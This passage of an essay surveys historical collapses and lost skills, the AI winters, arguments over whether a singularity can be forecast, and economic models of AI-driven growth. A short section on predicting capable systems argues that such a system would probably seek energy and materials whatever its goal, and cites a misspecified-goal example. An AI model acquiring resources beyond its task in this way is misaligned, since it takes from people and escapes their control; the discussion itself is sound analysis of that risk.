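Greece lost writing entirely, but Egyptians, Assyrians, Phoenicians and Cypriots went on using it. Eric Cline (2024), in *After 1177 B.C.*, compares how the region's societies fared and finds that the Phoenicians and Cypriots benefited from the new conditions while the Hittite state vanished. Drought may explain some of the difference. Manning and colleagues (2023), in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 BC*, found evidence of three exceptionally dry years in a row in tree rings from central Anatolia. A state with enough stored grain for one or two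 bad harvests might not have survived a third.

The Greeks eventually replaced the script they had lost with a better one. Their alphabet of about two dozen letters was far easier to learn, and they used it for poems, laws and jokes on drinking cups. Someone who compared Greek writing from 1250 BCE and 500 BCE, with no evidence from in between, would infer steady improvement.

### Roman lead

The western Roman economy is a harder case because its decline has no agreed date. One of the best records of it is lead in Greenland's ice. Roman smelters released lead when they extracted silver from ore, and the wind carried some of it to the Arctic, where it settled in the snow. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars, and imperial expansion during antiquity* (McConnell et al., 2018) measured the lead in ice from 1100 BCE to 800 CE, in enough detail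 to distinguish individual years. Emissions peaked in the first two centuries of the empire. They fell sharply at the time of the Antonine plague, which began in about 165, and again at the time of another plague in the third century, then stayed low for more than 500 years.

By this measure, the fall began about three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. It looks abrupt on a scale of a thousand years, but it lasted longer than any Roman's lifetime.

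Lead pollution is a risky measure of a whole economy because it mostly follows silver mining, much of it in Spain, and mines can run out while farming prospers. A follow-up study by McConnell and colleagues (2019) shows that Arctic lead pollution has fallen by more than 80% since the 1970s, because governments restricted leaded petrol and factory emissions. Someone relying on the ice record alone might wrongly conclude that industrial civilisation collapsed in about 1980.

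Other evidence does confirm a Roman decline, though at different times in different places. Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) traces everyday goods such as pots and roof tiles. In Britain, the potter's wheel went out of use in the early fifth century and did not return for generations. Some crafts fell below their pre-Roman level. The eastern Mediterranean continued to prosper well into the sixth century.

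Luke Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of collapse that draws on more than 400 societies, that ordinary people often gained when early states fell, because those states lived by extracting food and labour from them. He points out that people in Europe grew taller after the fall of Rome. Height is good evidence about diet and disease, but a smaller population also has more land per person, so the end of Roman taxes may not be the main reason.

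### The Black Death

The Black Death shows more clearly how the amount of land and the number of people affect output. On Crafts and Mills's figures for England, the population fell by about 45% and output per person rose by about 40%, so total output fell by about 23%.

Each of these changes was abrupt, and whether the plague counts as a catastrophe or a boost to living standards depends on which one a forecaster tracks. Figures per person also leave out the dead, so the average among survivors can rise even during a disaster.

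No important technique seems to have been lost in the Black Death, which helps explain why the long-run trend recovered. The plague makes "barely a nick" in Vinge's chart of technology against population, which covers tens of thousands of years.

### How a skill can fade without a disaster

A society can also lose techniques without a plague or invasion. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools in the older layers of Tasmanian sites, fewer in later layers, and none in those less than about 3,500 years old. When Europeans arrived, the islanders, perhaps 4,000 people, had one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded.

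Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners get lucky and surpass their teacher. A larger group has more learners and so a better luckiest learner, whom the next generation then copies. The result is

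change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill needs about 4,500 people to sustain it if α is nine times β, and about 12,400 if α is ten times β. A population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours therefore keeps its easy skills but gets worse at its hardest ones. Even if no one makes a noticeable mistake, these decline with each generation until people are making something simple enough to copy reliably.

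Critics have disputed both the model and the case. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that foragers make elaborate tools where food is risky to obtain, and that the Tasmanians' simpler tools were adequate for how they lived. Some of what they lacked may also have come into use on the mainland only after the separation, in which case they never lost it. Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the model's prediction depends on people learning from the best practitioner in the whole population, which they rarely do.

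Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted fishing tools in ten island societies and found 13 kinds on Malekula, which had 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000. Studies of foragers on continents have mostly found that climate and risk predict toolkits better than population does. Henrich's model shows that slow loss is possible, but the Tasmanian evidence is too thin to show that it happened there for the reason he proposed.

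### Concorde and Fogbank

Concorde cruised at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but only 14 of the aircraft ever entered airline service. A crash in 2000 killed 113 people, demand fell, maintenance costs rose, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. The ability to fly at supersonic speeds survived. Military pilots still fly as fast as Concorde did, and in January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft as a step towards a new airliner. Concorde's service ended because too few people would pay for it, much as the *Great Eastern* had been too large for its market.

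Still, a capability can be lost if nobody uses it. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material codenamed Fogbank for its W76 nuclear warheads, and some twenty years later it needed more. According to the Government Accountability Office (2009), the agency responsible had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it cost $69 million more than planned and took at least a year longer. Engineers eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential and that the modern plant had been removing it.

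Fogbank qualifies Mokyr's argument that industrial knowledge is hard to lose once it is in print. The people who made the material had never known the most important fact about the process, so it was not in print. But a large scientific workforce helped recover the process within years, while Greece went without writing for about four centuries. The time a loss would take to repair is often a better guide to its seriousness than how suddenly it happened.

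### Were the AI winters losses?

Researchers use "AI winter" for two periods in which funding and enthusiasm for artificial intelligence fell sharply. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it nearly ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research funders that AI had not delivered what its advocates promised, and they stopped supporting AI research at most universities. A boom followed in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for the specialized machines that ran many of these programs.

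Funding and expectations clearly reversed. What the machines could do did not. Chess gives the longest record:

| Year | Program | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | Played in tournaments at the level of an average club player |
| 1983 | Belle | Earned the title of master |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion in a match |

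This progress continued through both winters. The US Air Force and the European Commission also kept using translation software, and backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, became widely known in 1986, shortly before the second winter. The losses included the specialised machines, the companies that made them, and expert systems whose owners stopped updating the rules. Students also chose other subjects. The winters probably delayed AI by years. They were slowdowns in capability, though a forecaster who tracked only budgets would have seen a collapse.

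In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined a permanent winter in which a stall in software spreads to hardware. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to exploit more powerful hardware, and large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then see no reason to buy faster chips, so manufacturers stop developing them even though they have not reached a physical limit. The mechanism is plausible, but so far software has increased the demand for chips. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that neural networks moved from the fringe of AI to its centre after 2012, and these networks get better with more computing power.

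### Negative singularities

Singularity writers discuss bad outcomes but rarely distinguish them from losses. In his essay *Singularities and Nightmares*, the novelist David Brin describes four paths for this century: self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity, and a retreat into a more traditional society. A positive singularity would let ordinary people share in spectacular advances without compulsion. In a negative one, as Transpolitica quotes him, "a skyrocket of technological progress does occur", but in ways that people today would find loathsome.

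A negative singularity is a gain in capability that makes life worse. Of Brin's four paths, only self-destruction and retreat would be retrograde. Self-destruction would be abrupt, while retreat might be slow and voluntary. People may still welcome the effects of a retrograde change, since even the Black Death left some survivors better off. Brin holds that nobody can prove one path more likely than the others, which is true but doesn't mean the four are equally likely.

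Other writers apply the word "singularity" to almost any upheaval. Fabius Maximus' *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future* (2015) mentions "bad singularities" and reports that people who feared Peak Oil, a permanent decline in oil production, often described it as a dystopian singularity. Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas use the plural in the title of their 2011 article, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, which Grinin and colleagues list as part of the debate over Kurzweil's forecast. The plural makes sense if several transitions are possible, but then it is more important to state what each would change and in which direction.

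The fitted curves don't show whether the next change will be a gain or a loss. Bellina and colleagues report that researchers read a mathematical singularity as a sign of either approaching limits or an approaching leap. One of the timelines behind Modis's list of milestones came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who had added two undated future events. In the first, human activities devastate species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. Modis notes that some scientists would sooner assign these events to the next two dates on his S-curve, 2033 and 2078, than expect a technological singularity. He prefers to fill 2033 with achievements in AI, robotics and space travel. Both readings fit the curve because it was fitted only to the timing of changes.

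### Advances that bring losses

Progress in one technology can also hide a loss in another. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in 1795, and scurvy nearly vanished from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian lime juice, which contained far less vitamin C. Kenneth Carpenter (1986) recounts in *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* that few people noticed for decades, because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. Scurvy then came back on long polar expeditions, and doctors began to doubt that juice had ever been a cure.

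A recent case involves AI software that spots growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared different patients in different months, so the software may not explain the whole drop. Even if it does, doctors using the software could still perform better than they did before it was introduced.

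LePoire lists the loss of older skills, along with inadequate testing, among the ordinary drawbacks of rapid change. His example is just-in-time supply chains, which firms had tuned for normal conditions and which broke down in the Covid pandemic. He also cites Tainter's general explanation of collapse, in which societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists until the next addition takes more resources than it yields. At that point a simpler society can be more economical, and a shock that the state would once have absorbed can make it collapse.

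Nazaretyan expresses a related idea with two quantities, a society's technological power (T) and the quality of its cultural restraints on using that power (R). Protection from outside dangers, such as drought or invasion, rises with T, while protection from self-inflicted disaster rises with R but falls with T. A society that gains power faster than restraint therefore becomes safer from outside dangers but more likely to harm itself. He argues that societies which failed to adapt destroyed themselves, and that this is why violent deaths per head have fallen over the millennia even as weapons have become deadlier. The idea is hard to test because R has no agreed measure, so anyone can explain a collapse afterwards by saying that restraint must have been too weak.

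### Curves drawn through the survivors

If Nazaretyan is right about this selection, world history seems to rise smoothly partly because we look only at the total. He compares this to a choice of lens. From far enough away, human power and numbers climb steadily, but closer up, the paths of individual societies branch, break off and often turn down. He adds that each of the great transitions could have stalled or ended in collapse.

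World totals can hide a large regional collapse. Suppose a region with a tenth of world output loses half of it. World output falls by 5% and, at the farming era's growth rate of about 0.08% a year, recovers in 64 years. A series with one figure every few centuries may not show the loss at all. Roodman's model allows for random shocks, but its estimate of their size comes from world totals of this kind.

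Records of individual societies give a very different impression. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) examined the lifespans of 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, so long survival did not make states safer. Recovery was also common. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris et al., 2024) used radiocarbon dates to trace population in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Populations that had suffered more downturns were better at resisting and recovering from later ones. This could again be partly due to selection, since a population that never recovered had no later downturns to count.

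These regions and states mostly had neighbours who kept the lost skills, as the Phoenicians kept writing, but a world economy has no neighbours to do this. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse than earlier ones partly for this reason, and also because states now own nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves if trade stopped. Vinge thought that if no singularity came, repeated cycles of disaster and recovery, which he called the "Wheel of Time", were much more plausible than a long golden age. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such cycles would be. Industrial societies have also burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to start without the fuel that sustained the first.

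A forecast that contains only growth, fast or slow, is incomplete. If a serious reversal had a 1% chance of occurring each year, a trend would have a 61% chance of running for fifty years without one. Nobody knows the true probability, and history is a biased source for estimating it because people can study only the collapses that left survivors, however likely human extinction was.

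## Whether the far side of a singularity can be forecast

Forecasts of growth and of collapse both assume that people living before a break can say something about the world after it. Vinge denied that they can if the break brings minds greater than human. He first met the problem when he tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on how to reason about smarter minds, quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

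By 1993 Vinge had turned the novelist's problem into a claim about the real future, in which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The argument needs three premises:

1. Minds greater than human will come to decide most of what happens.
2. A lesser mind cannot predict the choices of a greater one.
3. Nobody can forecast a future without predicting the choices that shape it.

If all three hold, forecasts stop when such minds arrive. Vinge mostly argued for the first two and took the third for granted.

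In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of a singularity, and 13 did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* introduces their comments. In a message to the group, Vinge then claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that progress under it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second claim is much weaker than the claim that nothing beyond a singularity can be forecast.

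### Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Greater minds might need a long time to gain control of events. In the *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Max More argued that even superfast thinkers would have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. For example, designing a drug faster would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Ordinary forecasts would still work wherever such delays limit the speed of change, but the delays only postpone the date at which Vinge's argument applies.

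The claim that a lesser mind can't predict a greater one has a short proof in chess. Anyone who could always predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

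The rule also assumes that the forecaster has limited time and no machine. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second would need over six years to repeat one second of that search, but another computer could repeat it quickly. How much people can predict about a greater mind therefore depends partly on the tools they have by then.

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already know a good deal about how minds work. He expected the view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". Finney (1998) added that even if people were like ants beside such minds, ants can predict some of what humans do.

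These replies make total ignorance unlikely, but they don't show that people could predict the particular choices that matter most to them. Similarly, a goldfish can correctly expect food every morning but can't foresee that its owner is moving house.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Vinge's argument is weakest where it assumes that predicting an outcome requires predicting the choices that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. A poor player trying to predict the next move can only pick the best one they can find, so they would guess the same move whichever of the two was playing. Yet they can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not be able to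 predict each turn, but can still expect to arrive there.

*Vingean uncertainty* adds a second machine to the example. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance. The second machine picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the forecast of the game's result is very different. A surprising move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if the random machine does.

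To predict a result in this way, the observer has to know what the player wants and that the player is much stronger than the opponent. The observer knows a chess player's goal from the rules of the game, but no such rules specify what a future machine will want. The result is also uncertain if Kasparov plays someone equally strong, and several superhuman systems with conflicting aims might be closely matched. Even when the prediction is sound, "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of final positions, and someone who cared about what happened to a particular pawn would learn almost nothing from it.

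Some predictions about a capable system are possible even when its goal is unknown. An explorer who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy and materials help with almost any large project, so a capable system would probably try to obtain them. Its goal would determine whether it left enough for anyone else.

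### A black hole or a watershed

Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole, and Eden treats the black hole's event horizon as both a point of no return and a limit on what outsiders can see. Taken literally, the comparison allows more forecasting than its users suggest. Outsiders can measure a black hole's mass, and general relativity describes much of what happens inside. It predicts, for instance, that someone who fell into a non-rotating black hole as massive as the one at the centre of the Milky Way would reach its singularity within about a minute. Outsiders can't observe events beyond the horizon, but they can still apply a theory that they have tested elsewhere.

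Maxwell's singular points are points of instability, not hidden regions. In his *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, delivered in Cambridge in 1873, he called a system unstable if an infinitely small change in its present state could make a finite difference later. His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and a word that starts a war. On a watershed, a deviation too small to notice can determine which of two valleys a person goes down into.

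The two images have different practical implications. If a horizon hides everything beyond it, people can decide whether and when to cross, but they have no reason to prefer one way of crossing to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection to Vinge in 1998, arguing that anyone who believed the far side was completely unpredictable would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

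At a watershed, by contrast, the best time to act is early, while a small push can still decide the outcome. Maxwell wrote that all great results of human effort depend on using such moments when they occur. Transpolitica cites him to argue that people should act before a singularity passes beyond their control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly calls the challenges that advanced AI may bring, such as new weapons and the rights of digital beings, "forks in the road" that may go badly unless people prepare.

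In one essay, Vinge described an opaque wall but also wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche and that people are free to set the initial conditions. He admitted that people might not know which nudge was right. This is the main difficulty with Maxwell's advice, because an instability magnifies mistaken pushes as much as good ones. Acting early makes sense only if people can tell which outcome is better and can push harder than the chance disturbances around them.

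Maxwell also thought that singular points were isolated and took up no appreciable part of life. Between them, one could predict crowds from statistics and individuals from their settled character. On this view, the far side of a singularity might be easier to forecast than the passage through it, since a rock that has reached the valley floor tends to stay there. But Maxwell also held that higher beings have more singular points, which would make superhuman minds harder to predict than people.

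### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper identified a limit on forecasting that applies even without superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge.

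Karl Popper argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because someone who worked out next year's theory in advance would already have the theory. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of a person in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. That person has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it. The argument covers only knowledge that nobody has yet, since a teacher can predict what a pupil will soon work out. Popper applied it to calculating machines as well as people, so even a superhuman machine could not foresee its own discoveries.

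Popper accepted that many other predictions remain possible. Economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Engineers can say what kind of shelter will withstand a typhoon, even if they don't know when one will come. Many scientific laws also rule out certain achievements, such as building a machine that runs forever without a source of energy.

People can also predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. The scientists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 planned to finish in 15 years. They finished in 13, partly by using sequencing machines that didn't exist when they started. They had a clear target and a method that already worked, though slowly, so they could forecast the result before anyone had invented the faster machines.

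If Popper is right, forecasters have never been able to predict new ideas, and a singularity would make an old problem worse. Even the best economists of the early industrial revolution expected growth to end. The limit of what can be forecast also moves as time passes, because it always lies just beyond what people know. Vinge's distinctive claim is that this limit will suddenly move much closer to the present. Whether it does depends on how fast machines make discoveries as well as on how clever they are.

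### A future without precedents

Historians have also asked whether the future grows out of the past. Reinhart Koselleck, a German historian of ideas, argued that Europeans between about 1750 and 1850 came to see history as a single process, in which the future would differ from the past but develop from it. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that this view no longer describes how people think. In his view, people since the Second World War have come to expect changes that do not develop out of anything earlier, so past, present and future no longer form one continuous history. His examples come from technology, ecology and nuclear war.

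Neither a nuclear war that killed everyone nor the creation of minds greater than human would be a further stage of the warfare or progress that came before it. Riebeling (2021), in *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, praises Simon for separating this outlook from older philosophies of progress. But Simon writes about what people expect, and a widespread expectation of unprecedented change is not evidence that such a change will come, or that experience will be useless if it does.

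The expectation may also be less new than Simon suggests. Koselleck quoted Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1840, after half a century of revolutions, that "the past has ceased to throw its light upon the future". *Critique of nation-state history is still relevant*, a reply to Simon from the University of Oulu, agrees that technology and ecology now shape how people imagine good and bad futures, but treats talk of changing times as common to various periods of history. The French historian François Hartog takes nearly the opposite view in *Regimes of Historicity* (2003), arguing that Western societies have become absorbed in the present and lost their orientation towards the future.

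The more serious objection for a forecaster is that a change can be unprecedented in one respect and familiar in others. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power, but the governments that owned them still formed alliances, spied on one another and negotiated treaties. A forecaster in 1945 who discarded all earlier knowledge of states would have done worse than one who kept most of it. A world run by superhuman minds might preserve much less, but forecasters can't infer how much from the fact that the change is unprecedented.

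### Two camps and the burden of proof

Fisher and Severini, two political theorists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that assumptions about history also divide people who have the same technical evidence. They ask why people disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society at all. They leave aside whether its effects would be good or bad.

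| Camp | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society (Vinge, Kurzweil) | AI will probably transform society (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts are impossible or not worth making (the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the usual ones are wrong (Modis) |

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what period a forecaster should study, and what course technology follows. Kurzweil starts from the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. For the course of technology, Fisher and Severini compare how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow, where bottlenecks are problems that hold back further innovation. If innovations grow faster, progress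 accelerates towards a singularity. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates.

A forecast's assumptions can be hard to see. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's extrapolations and instead relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini reply that the experts may have absorbed the same ideas, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. This is a good reason to give the surveys less weight, but it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong.

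Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. In their view, anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon has to argue that machine intelligence is possible and identifiable, that history follows much the same pattern over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Defenders of the strong version have to be certain of all three claims. This is a sound criticism of certainty, because if each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%.

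The weak version doesn't depend on all three, however. AI could transform an economy even if nobody agreed it was intelligent. Machines could pass the human level through linear progress, as in one of the models Sandberg reviewed. A forecaster can also argue from what existing systems do and how they improve, without any theory of history.

Anyone who denies that AI will transform society this century also needs a reason to think that the obstacles will last that long. Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92%. Skeptics who refuse to make long-range forecasts avoid such errors, but they can't also claim that a transformation is unlikely. How much proof is needed also depends on the decision. A 10% chance of a transformation is far from proof that one is coming, but it may be enough to justify preparing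 for one.

Belief that a transformation is inevitable can help to bring it about. Companies and governments that expect AGI will race to build it first. Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, when he wrote that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose father caused his own death by trying to escape a prophecy. Forecasters of AGI and their audience can change when it arrives, unlike those who forecast an eclipse.

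### Timing, constraints and outcomes

Arguments against forecasting a singularity do not affect all forecasts equally.

| Forecast | Example | What could make it fail | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When superhuman AI arrives | Unforeseen discoveries, or a decision to speed up or stop | A range of dates with probabilities |
| Constraints | No signal travels faster than light | Mistakes in present-day science | Most of it |
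| Conditional outcome | A system far stronger than its rivals achieves a known goal | A mistake about its goal or its rivals | The forecast, if its conditions hold |
| Detailed outcome | How people spend their days afterwards | Choices and inventions that nobody can foresee | Very little |

Vinge's argument does not rule out forecasts of timing, because the arrival of greater minds depends on what happens before they exist. In 1998 he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all because of unmanageably complex software. Popper's argument does affect timing, since the date may depend on ideas that nobody has had. Transpolitica says that, at the extremes, AGI might need a dozen conceptual breakthroughs, or a single idea might solve what now look like separate problems. It therefore recommends stating the probability of arrival by a given date instead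 of naming a year.

Forecasts about constraints hold up best past a singularity, because constraints apply whatever a greater mind chooses to do. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball table, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks the ball hits, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path any further. A measurement a thousand times finer, if physics allowed one, would add only about four bounces. Yet anyone can predict that the ball will eventually roll to the bottom, because the table slopes.

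Some supposed constraints are more reliable than others. The superconductor of 1987 worked at temperatures that the leading theory had seemed to rule out. The conservation of energy has passed far more tests than any theory of a particular class of materials. Even reliable constraints exclude few of the futures that people hope for or fear, since human extinction and a golden age are both compatible with the speed-of-light limit.

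Bostrom went further and forecast outcomes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that, if several independent systems competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Both forecasts depend on assumptions about a system's goals. For example, a system whose only goal was to prove theorems on one planet might never leave it.

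He also proposed predicting the goals themselves. People will design the first superintelligence, so unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it and will shape the world to match. Forecasters could then focus on people, whom they understand much better. But they would have to predict who will build the system, what those people will want, and whether they can give a machine the same goals. Bostrom noted that a mistake in giving the machine its goals could produce a superintelligence that tries to make as many park benches as possible.

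## Forecasts that AI will break the trend of economic growth

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these revolutions as the most significant developments in history. Comparing AI's effects with theirs gives forecasters a way to tell afterwards whether AI transformed society.

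Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, was the main driver. It would also qualify if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers. Only the test about jobs and wages can be applied before historians judge what drove a transition. It measures what AI could do, so AI might pass it years before firms replaced many workers.

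Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. The industrial revolution itself supports this objection, because Britain's faster growth after 1822 would have been hard to notice even ten years later.

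Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, replaced the comparison with a growth rate. Her draft report defines transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. The world economy would then double every three or four years, which anyone could check in published statistics. But this definition leaves out AI that changes politics or warfare without making the world much richer. The industrial revolution would not have met the threshold either, because world growth never came near 20%. Cotra put the chance of reaching her threshold at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

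### Labour that grows with output

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asked whether economics gives good reason to dismiss such forecasts. His argument starts from Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas, which ended in the richest countries around 1880, when extra output began to raise incomes instead of population. Since then, income per person in those countries has grown by about 2% a year.

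Davidson then imagines AI that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Firms could build more workers the way they build machines, by investing part of their output. The supply of labour would grow with output, as it did before 1880. Each round of investment would bring a larger percentage gain than the last, as in Roodman's imaginary economy.

One obvious difficulty is that new ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe this with the equation

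yearly improvement in technology = A^φ × R

where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent φ has the same role as in Sandberg's growth equation. Bloom and colleagues, using about eighty years of American data, estimated it at −2.1, which Davidson rounds to −2. At that value, each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain eight times as costly in research effort.

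Whether AI could overcome this depends on how much of the work machines do. Suppose they have a share *a* in both production and research, measured by the share of income that goes to capital, while people and land account for the rest. The argument takes three steps:

1. A 1% improvement in technology raises output, and people invest some of the gain in more machines, which raise output further. In the end the stock of machines is 1/(1 − a)% larger.
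2. Because machines do a share *a* of the research, research effort rises by a/(1 − a)%.
3. To keep technology growing at the same rate, research effort has to rise by (1 − φ)%, which is 3% if φ is −2.

Growth therefore accelerates if

a / (1 − a) > 1 − φ

Capital's share is now about 0.4, so the left side is 0.67, far below 3. It would reach 3 if capital's share rose to 0.75. If AI replaced all human labour and only land and natural resources stayed fixed, with a share of 0.1, the left side would be 9. Falling returns to research would make such an economy grow more slowly but would not stop its growth from accelerating.

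Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth (above 30% a year) at more than a third. Together these give a probability of at least 10%, though an appendix puts his overall estimate at about 30%. By contrast, every economist in the survey he cites thought it at least 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and no information about how advanced AI might speed up growth.

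No country has grown by 30% a year for any length of time, and even China averaged only 9.5% between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replies that world growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% soon after 1900, so people who ruled out unprecedented rates would have been wrong each time. This is a good answer to the claim that 30% is impossible, but it doesn't make 30% likely. The two earliest dates also rest on very rough data.

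### One task that machines cannot do

The condition above uses a formula in which plentiful machines can largely make up for scarce workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones assume the opposite, that every task is essential. They express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If it is above 1, enough machine work can replace human work entirely, but if it is below 1, the scarcest task limits total output.

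For example, an economy might consist of ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of one half. Total output is then

10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where each x is the output of one task, starting at 1. Machines take over nine tasks and increase the output of each by 30% a year. The tenth, perhaps caring for the sick, still needs people, and its output stays the same.

| Year | Output of each automated task | Total output | Growth over the next year | Share of spending on the tenth task |
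|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 14 | 6.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 15 | 51 | 8.5 | 3.6% | 85% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 1.1% | 95% |

Total output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however well the machines perform. Once the automated goods are cheap and abundant, people spend nearly all their money on the one thing that is still scarce. Similarly, farming's share of the economy shrank as its productivity rose enormously. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies it to health care and education, which have become relatively more expensive because they are hard to make more efficient.

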